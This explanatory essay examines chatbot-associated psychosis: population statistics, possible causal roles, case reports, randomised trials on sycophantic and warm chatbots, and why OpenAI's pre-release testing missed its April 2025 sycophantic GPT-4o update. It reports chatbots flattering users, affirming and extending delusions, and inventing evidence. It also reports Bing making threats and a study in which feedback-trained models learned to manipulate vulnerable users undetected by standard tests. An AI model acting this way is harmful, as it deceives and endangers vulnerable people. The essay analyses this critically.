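If chatbots were making many people psychotic, new cases of psychosis should rise across the population, but whether they have is still an open question. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, calls for studies that follow whole populations over time to find out how common such harm is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* sorts 119 publications into five categories, including conceptual work, tests of chatbots' replies to written cases, and studies that correlate problematic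 use with symptoms. None of the five categories is for studies that count new cases of psychosis in a population.

A real increase in psychosis could go unnoticed even with good statistics. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million inhabitants. If 50 in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year, which is near the middle of the range in the National Institute of Mental Health's guide, the region has about 700 new cases a year. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by 25, and sometimes by 50. Olsen and colleagues found 11 patients with chatbot-related delusions in almost three years. If the true number were ten times as high and every one were a new case of psychosis, that would add about 40 cases a year, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

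National figures would be less affected by chance, but changes in drug use, diagnostic habits or access to care could still hide an effect of that size or be mistaken for one. Hospital statistics would also leave out anyone who, like Brooks, recovered without being admitted. Researchers would learn more from records that show which patients use chatbots and how much. The case report recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose.

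## Does the chatbot cause the harm?

A count of cases cannot show whether chatbots make people ill, because heavy use and delusions can go together for several reasons. The chatbot may start a psychosis, or worsen one that is already under way. It may supply only the subject of a delusion that the person would have had anyway. Or the person may be up all night with the chatbot because he is already ill. These possibilities differ in what would have happened without the chatbot, and so in the evidence that would favour them:

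| Possibility | Without the chatbot | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| It starts the psychosis | The person would have stayed well, at least for longer | Heavy use comes before the first symptoms, and new psychoses are more common in users than in similar non-users |
| It worsens a psychosis | The person would have been ill, but less severely or more briefly | Symptoms grow after affirming replies and ease when these stop, while treatment stays the same |
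| It supplies only the content | The person would have been just as ill, with a delusion about something else | More delusions concern AI, but the number and course of psychoses do not change |
| Illness drives the use | The person would have been just as ill, and awake at night with something else | Sleeplessness, agitation or odd ideas appear before use increases |

More than one row of the table can apply to the same person. Olisaeloka and colleagues find it equally plausible that psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux proposed four roles for the chatbot. The catalyst, amplifier and object roles correspond to the first three rows of the table, and the co-author role could fit either of the first two. Their typology has no role for illness that leads to chatbot use, because it classifies what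 the chatbot does.

An experiment that encouraged delusions would be unethical, but a company could run an A/B test that gives some users a less agreeable version and compares how many in each group show signs of psychosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-tenth fall from its weekly figure of 0.07% of users, OpenAI would need roughly 2.2 million users in each group, a tiny share of its total. The test would show whether agreeableness contributes to the signs, but not whether using any chatbot does.

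### A patient with no earlier psychosis

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional called Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, but she had never been psychotic or manic. Her studies and her job had given her a firm understanding of how language models work.

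After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night, gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her that she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

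Her doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. The delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she returned to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent another three days in hospital.

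At least five things had changed before Ms. A's relapse: she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, gone back to ChatGPT and lost sleep. Any of these, or several together, could explain why she fell ill again. A recurrence is better evidence of a cause when little else has changed. For example, if a rash clears when a patient stops taking a drug and returns when she starts again, the drug is probably the cause.

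ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by the time of Ms. A's relapse. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If she could become psychotic with so little affirmation, GPT-4o's affirmation is less likely to be the whole explanation for her first episode, although that episode may also have left her more vulnerable to a second.

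The chat log from the first episode is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the relapse. Ms. A came up with the idea of finding her brother, and she was short of sleep before she opened ChatGPT. But the log shows that ChatGPT's replies built on her idea in the hours before her admission. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped her delusions form, unlike a television that features in an ordinary delusion. They cannot say whether she would have become psychotic that night anyway. The chatbot could also have contributed just by keeping her awake.

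In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, said the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot is the cause.

In other cases, it is clearer what started the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose mania was set off by a substance. The chatbot then appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. If so, it worsened a psychosis it had not started. Pierre and colleagues also mention a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The chatbot's advice started that illness, but through the chemical's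 effects rather than persuasion.

### The sceptical case

Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots are a primary cause of psychosis. They argue that if conversation alone could make a healthy person psychotic, clinicians should be seeing far more cases, because so many people use chatbots. When Torous read the news reports, he expected a wave of such patients, but he told Harvard Gazette that it never came. Nielsen and Osler find it more plausible that chatbots worsen existing problems, and that people who are already vulnerable seek out intense conversations.

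Their argument is a good one against the idea that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, but it does not rule out a rare effect. Peanuts, for example, are safe for most people but still cause allergic reactions in a few.

A predisposition to psychosis does not rule out the chatbot as a cause. Nielsen and Osler point out that substance-induced psychosis also seems to require some predisposition, yet doctors still call it substance-induced. Hudon and Stip use a stress-vulnerability model, in which people differ in how prone they are to psychosis and a chatbot is a new source of stress acting on that proneness.

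Nielsen and Osler also suggest that many of the people in the press reports had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, often without an obvious trigger, and clear up within days or weeks. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has published proper diagnoses for most of these people. If it is right, someone who recovered after giving up the chatbot might have recovered in the same few weeks anyway, so his family can't safely conclude that giving it up was the cause.

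The historical argument that delusions have always incorporated the technology of their time is also relevant to whether chatbots cause harm. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) apply it to chatbots in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a narrative review, cites recent patients who believed that social media platforms or their phones were reading their thoughts. If phones had not existed, these patients would probably have blamed something else.

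Carlbring and Andersson mainly dispute that "AI psychosis" is a new illness, but they concede a good deal about the chatbot's influence. They write that a chatbot's interactivity makes it easier to collude with a delusion, whereas a therapist should acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion. Their position is compatible with chatbots worsening psychosis, since a new technology can aggravate an existing illness.

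Nielsen and Osler make a similar concession. They suggest that long use could cause "existential drift", in which a person's sense of what is real gradually separates from the shared world. The chatbot feels like another person but has no viewpoint of its own that could correct the user's. They do not claim that this drift is psychosis, and their argument is based on philosophy rather than data.

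### Why a chatbot differs from a radio

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues make the main case that chatbots affect delusions differently from radio. In *Delusions by design?* (2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues warn that conversations with chatbots appear to amplify psychotic thinking. Augustin and colleagues develop the argument in a review that Morrin co-wrote. A radio station broadcasts the same programme to everyone, so a listener who hears a secret message has to supply it himself, and the next programme will not build on it. A chatbot responds to the message he thinks he has found and writes more about it, for him alone and for as long as he likes.

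The review gives an example from press reports about Soelberg. He asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. ChatGPT reportedly told him he had a good eye and claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother was angry that he had switched off their shared printer, it reportedly suggested she was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance device.

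If those reports are accurate, ChatGPT not only gave Soelberg's delusions a topic but also added evidence and drew his mother into them. The reports do not show how much worse he became as a result. He was already looking for codes in receipts and may well have found some without help. Augustin and colleagues leave open whether conversation with chatbots is a new route to delusions or a stronger version of an old one.

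They are also cautious about people who were previously well. These people may be vulnerable for ordinary reasons, such as preferring information that confirms what they already think, rather than because of the disorganised thinking found in schizophrenia. Nielsen and Osler quote an earlier paper by Morrin's group that called it an open question whether a chatbot can cause lasting psychosis in someone with no history and few risk factors.

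### Sorting patients by the chatbot's role

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied the four roles from Flathers's typology to patients. They searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 73 who had a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. In 28 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining patient fitted none of the roles.

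Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI, but their notes mention no chatbot use. If the notes are complete, these patients took the idea of AI from the culture around them, much as earlier patients did with radio. The remaining 17 patients used chatbots for harmless purposes such as finding recipes, so a psychotic disorder does not by itself make chatbot use harmful.

Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 (18%) whose use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Another explanation is that clinicians ask new patients more questions about what they have been doing lately.

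Patients with a first episode of psychosis may have had earlier psychiatric problems. Sixteen of the 28 patients had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, including at least five of those with a first episode. That may explain why the raters called the chatbot a catalyst in so few cases, since they reserved that label for cases in which the person had been well.

The study cannot test whether chatbots worsen psychosis, because the raters chose the 28 patients whose notes suggested that this had happened. The absence of cases in which a chatbot helped create the delusion is also weak evidence, because clinicians may note that a patient talks to ChatGPT about being a prophet but seldom note whether the patient or the chatbot first suggested it. Bergson and colleagues want future studies to include chat logs.

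### Trials that lasted for weeks

Randomised trials can show cause more directly, because researchers assign people to chatbots at random. Three papers report trials in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks: *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI; *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025); and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers measured outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and satisfaction with other people, but none measured psychosis.

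| Trial | Participants | Dose | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or one of two voice styles; personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | How far the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; access to earlier chats |
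| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 12 conversations in three weeks | An agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |

Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier (a regression coefficient of 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), depended on it more emotionally (0.10) and reported more compulsive use (0.04). This is the trial's best-known result, but time spent talking was not randomised. Participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. The researchers adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, but this does not remove the problem.

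Their comparisons between randomly assigned groups were more reassuring. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though these advantages shrank with heavy use. Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

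A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to label more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence, and again the study could not show which came first. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so a trial that reports only averages could miss a large effect on a few people.

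Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, so that its replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. On 100-point scales, the warm versions increased participants' sadness at parting by 6 points compared with the cold ones, their sense of being understood by 10 and their reliance on the chatbot by just under 3. Participants found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, yet their sadness at parting grew. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more comes to want it more while liking it less. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level.

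This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can cause attachment. However, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations) and relied on the chatbot more (by almost 9 points). Fang and colleagues found less dependence among people assigned personal topics, but the comparison group chose their own topics and may have picked personal ones anyway.

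Kirk and colleagues' result on consciousness comes closest to a delusional spiral. After four weeks, users of the warm versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points. In a separate trial with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that repetition matters. All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' logs wrote at some point as if their chatbot were conscious. But most of Kirk's participants still did not think that AI is conscious, and the result shows a small change of opinion rather than a fixed belief.

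Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy directly, using a version of GPT-4o. They chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of about 0.2), so a randomly chosen person from the higher group would score above one from the lower group about 56% of the time.

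The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt understood by them or how humble they were about their opinions. It left people more certain of their views than the challenging chatbot did, but no more certain than the neutral one did. This strengthens the suspicion that Cheng and colleagues' results are partly due to disapproval.

Participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It should have risen if repeated affirmation steadily strengthened their convictions, so this is some evidence against the feedback loop in ordinary users. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation and participants chose from a list of everyday topics. The study therefore did not test what happens when someone spends weeks developing one theory with a chatbot that has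 already praised it.

Participants in all three trials used chatbots far less than the people in the reported spirals did. Fang's participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user reached about 13 hours. Brooks spent 300 hours in three weeks. The trials were also far too small to detect an effect on psychosis. Even at the National Institute of Mental Health's highest estimate, researchers would expect about 0.3 new cases among all 4,373 participants during the trials. If chatbots tripled the risk, they would still expect only about one.

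### How strong is each causal claim?

The best-supported claim is that chatbots worsen some psychoses. In chat logs, chatbots endorse delusions and add to them, and clinicians in several places describe patients whose symptoms worsened with use. The effect is probable, but its size is unknown, and it remains unproven because nobody has compared similar patients who did and did not use a chatbot.

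In some patients, AI almost certainly supplies only the content of the delusion. The clearest examples are the Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. But this explanation does not fit Brooks, whose transcript shows ChatGPT inventing successful tests of his theory and arguing that he was not deluded.

Illness probably causes some of the heavy use as well. Someone who is manic may want to talk at four in the morning, when a chatbot is still available. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites early evidence that people at high risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media problematically. Nobody has yet measured how much of the chatbot use in the reported cases began this way. Doing so would require comparing dated chat logs with the first signs of illness. Even where illness came first, the chatbot's replies could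 have made it worse.

The claim with the least support is that talking to a chatbot can by itself cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The Vanderbilt raters found three possible examples in clinical notes. Ms. A had gone without sleep and was taking a stimulant. A chatbot may occasionally tip a vulnerable, exhausted person into psychosis, but no published case rules out other explanations.

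## Why did testing before release miss the harm?

A developer can check whether a chatbot affirms false beliefs without knowing how often this makes people ill. OpenAI tests each new version of ChatGPT's model before release, yet in April 2025 it released a version so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds accounts from current and former employees, more than 40 of whom spoke to The New York Times.

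### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year. For each one, it trained the model further with several reward signals, which score a reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each score gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and more recent data.

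Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two teams each propose a change that gives approval one-fifth of the total weight. With either change alone, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so each change passes its test. With both, approval gets two-fifths of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

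The employees put the blame more narrowly on the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way before. But OpenAI may have done so, since it described such feedback as a regular part of its training and called the new signal "additional" in its second post.

### Good test results and an objection from staff

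Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI's "offline" tests, which use prepared material instead of live users, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health.

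The company then ran an A/B test, and a version that employees called HH clearly won. Users preferred its replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day.

For the last check, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand. A member told the Times that it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

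In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts may describe the same remarks, because excessive praise is also a matter of tone. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff found the problem before release, and inadequate testing was not the company's main problem.

OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. This is easier to see afterwards, because a manager who hears that a version feels off, but has good results from thousands of users, can't easily tell a real fault from a matter of taste. A sycophancy score would have helped settle the disagreement, but OpenAI's release tests didn't include one.

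### A quick withdrawal to another sycophantic version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

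Within a weekend, the public noticed the flattery that the tests had missed, but the people who complained were those who found it ridiculous.

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

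HH cannot explain the best-known cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and Allan Brooks asked his question about pi a week after OpenAI rolled it back. HH was available for only a few days, so most of the long conversations in the 2025 reports must have taken place on versions that the company had tested, released and not withdrawn.

### Tests were shorter than the conversations

OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Other developers had the same problem. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) notes that most safety tests used a single message, and that the longer tests mostly simulated users with bad intentions.

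Researchers tested GPT-4o and three other models for 14 human-like behaviours, including validating the user and claiming to have feelings. Another language model played an ordinary user in 960 conversations with each model. Each conversation had five turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. For most behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came in turns two to five, so a test that scored only the first reply would have missed them.

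This does not show that the models became more human-like as they went on, because about four-fifths of a rare behaviour's first appearances would fall in the last four of the five turns even if it were equally likely in every turn. The researchers also found that one human-like reply made others more likely in the next turn, which is better evidence that the conversation itself matters. Five turns is still very short compared with a transcript like Brooks's.

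OpenAI did test some longer conversations. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety, describes tests in which more than 100 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave. The first ten had single-turn conversations, and later groups of up to 65 people also had longer ones. Much of this testing concerned the new voice feature.

The company tested whether GPT-4o could move people towards a chosen political position. In one study with over 3,800 participants, it measured how far conversations and audio clips shifted their political preferences, and asked again a week later. The voice model was no more persuasive than a human. But the study didn't test whether the model strengthened beliefs people already held, so a model could appear safe on this test and still reinforce a delusion.

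In August 2025, after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. A test that stopped after the first reply would miss the later failure. Later experiments have measured how added context changes models' replies.

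Conversation length does not explain every failure. In the same post, OpenAI imagined a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and believes he can drive around the clock. It conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. Testing a single message from such a user could have revealed the problem before release.

### Testers differed from the people who came to harm

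In an offline test, the model has no notes about the user unless the designers add a stored history, so the test can miss how it responds to someone with six months of cross-session memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The effect could be concentrated in a few people with long histories, in which case an average would hide it.

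The outside experts who tested GPT-4o also knew they were running a test. They got it to produce conspiracy theories, and OpenAI listed this as a known misinformation problem, adding that misinformation might be more persuasive when spoken. But a tester who asks for a conspiracy theory knows that it is false and can stop when the job is done. She learns what the model will write, but very little about how it would affect someone who was frightened, sleepless and inclined to believe it.

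A company can't ethically test this on people at risk of psychosis, but it can simulate users in distress.

Unlike the hand tests, the A/B test involved real users with their own memories and troubles. Mental health professionals told the Times that studies suggest 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users resemble the wider population, that would be 50 to 150 of every 1,000 people in the test. The test probably included vulnerable users, but OpenAI was measuring other things about them.

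### Approval and return visits counted as success

In A/B tests, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By April 2025, the number of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the measure as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

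She is probably right about most people. But Brooks, who used ChatGPT for more than ten hours a day, would have looked like an exceptionally satisfied customer. Suppose that 70 of 100,000 users in an A/B test fall into a spiral and go from using ChatGPT three days a week to seven. The group's average rises by only 0.0028 days a week. Nobody would notice a change that small, and even if they did, they would see it as an improvement.

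Training on approval can also teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent, gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were in this second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others sensible advice.

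A tester with an ordinary profile would have seen nothing wrong with that model. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too, and some of the manipulative models scored better on them than they had before training. The description the model received in the experiment hinted fairly openly at who was vulnerable, whereas ChatGPT would have to infer this from a user's messages or from memory. The result still shows that a company could add a sycophancy test and fail to find the users at greatest risk.

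In April 2025 OpenAI's release process did not include even a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on emotional reliance and on mirroring (a model's tendency to imitate the user), but that work did not yet affect release decisions. The Times reports that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI quickly learned to measure sycophancy once it tried. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored sycophancy on prepared messages and measured it in early A/B tests, according to figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Since OpenAI could measure this in August, it probably could have done so in April if it had made the work a priority.

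A useful test would also have needed a fixed limit on sycophancy. If OpenAI had compared HH only with GG, which was itself sycophantic, it might have accepted a slightly worse version, then another slightly worse than that.

### How many testers, and for how long?

Even with the right measure, a test needs enough people. OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week gives a rough idea of how many. If testers resemble ordinary users, the chance that none of *n* testers shows such signs within a week is:

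(1 − 0.0007)ⁿ

| Testers observed for one week | Chance that none shows signs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,300 | 5% |

With 1,000 testers, OpenAI would have about an even chance of seeing no case. The chance of missing the harm is higher, because many of the users in the 0.07% would be ill even without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT contributed to the signs in only a tenth of them, there would be a 93% chance that none of the 1,000 testers was such a case.

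A single case would also reveal little, since some users show signs whichever version they have. A company would need roughly 34,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%. That is far too many for testing by hand but easy for an A/B test, which would have needed only about one in 7,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time. Someone would also have had to look for the signs, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

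Adding users does not help if the test is too short. Suppose a delusion takes three weeks of conversation with a new version to form. A one-week test would end before the delusion could form, whether it had 1,000 users or 100 million. Some people may enter the test two weeks into a spiral and become deluded during it, but the comparison group will include similar people, and the new version will have had only one week to make a difference.

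A one-week test might barely have caught a spiral as short as Eugene Torres's, but not a longer one like Brooks's or Christian Faith Madison's. OpenAI's two posts don't give the length of its A/B test or the number of users in it. At five major updates a year, a six-month test would still be running when the next two versions came out.

This limit applies only to watching people. A tester can check the chatbot's side within minutes by giving the model a transcript of a conversation that has already run for three weeks and seeing how it continues. OpenAI later adopted this approach, and by the time of GPT-5.1 its offline tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models. Such tests cannot show what happens to the user, and a company that builds them from past failures will mostly find kinds of failure it has seen before.

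### Was the risk unfamiliar?

OpenAI's main defence is that the problem was new. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Times that the company learned of "new behaviour we hadn't seen before" from puzzling emails users sent in March 2025. In its second post, OpenAI added that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

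Earlier research considerably weakens that defence. Williams and colleagues note that Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) had shown that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to this. Williams and colleagues' experiment, published five months before HH, used the kind of feedback that OpenAI then added to its training. They also warned that users may reward a reply immediately and suffer from it only later.

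OpenAI had also seen warning signs in its own work. In 2020, an app called Replika was using the company's language model to let people create chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

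In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. A year later, some GPT-4o testers wrote to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. The messages seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to study how such effects might develop over longer periods. The company also warned that a model that stores details about its users could make them dependent on it.

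The defence is stronger for delusions. The studies from 2022 and 2023 concerned agreement with users' beliefs, and the Replika debate concerned attachment and crisis advice. Neither would have given OpenAI reason to expect a case like Brooks's. But OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and the company could have tested whether HH followed those guidelines without foreseeing delusions.

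## How long did it take to recognise the pattern?

OpenAI publicly admitted in August 2025 that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion, about five months after its leaders received a wave of strange emails from users. By then the first published warning was two years old. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, had written in August 2023 that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis, so at least one person had foreseen what OpenAI later called new behaviour. Clinicians, journalists and developers each saw part of what followed:

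| Date | Clinicians | Journalists, courts and the public | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Prosecutors describe Jaswant Singh Chail's chats with a companion app | |
| August 2023 | Østergaard's first editorial | | |
| October 2024 | | Sewell Setzer's mother sues Character.AI | |
| March 2025 | | A mother complains to a US regulator about her son's delusions | Strange emails reach OpenAI's leaders |
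| May 2025 | | Rolling Stone reports on "spiritual fantasies" (May 4) | |
| June 2025 | | Futurism (June 10) and The New York Times (June 13) report more cases | OpenAI gives the press its first statements |
| July 2025 | Østergaard submits a second editorial | | |
| August 2025 | | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI (August 26) | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o "fell short" |
| October 2025 | | Steven Adler publishes his analysis of Brooks's transcript (October 2) | OpenAI publishes its first estimates of affected users (October 27) |

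### A warning before there were clinical cases

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard recalls that he had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. According to Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), he argued that a chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine. He thought this contradiction could bring on psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas.

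He had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, a user believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. That was a fairly safe prediction, since people have long had delusions about new technology. In another, a user believes he has worked out a plan to save the planet with ChatGPT's help. This is much closer to what happened to Brooks, because the chatbot helps build the delusion.

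Østergaard published his concern in 2023 in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, a journal that engineers have little reason to read. He urged clinicians to get to know chatbots so that they could recognise related symptoms. His later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, calls the concern "merely based on speculation". The 2023 article was still getting about 100 views a month in May 2025. In June it got more than 1,300, so most of its readers probably found it because of the news.

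Anyone could have run a first check on the idea with a free ChatGPT account. For the later editorial, Østergaard opened one and pretended to be mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, kept up with his jumps from topic to topic, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency based on astrology. When he stopped pretending and asked whether it could see the problem, it listed the risks accurately. He concedes that this was a single conversation and that he set out to prove a point. The test also doesn't show how the weaker models of 2023 would have replied.

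### Why the earlier cases looked unrelated

Chail, a user of the companion app Replika, broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Court records show that he believed his chatbot was an angel that had encouraged his plan, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Prosecutors described the chats a month before Østergaard's editorial, so one possible case was already public. But Chail had also worn a Star Wars costume and threatened the monarch, so newspaper readers could easily have seen the chatbot as just another strange detail.

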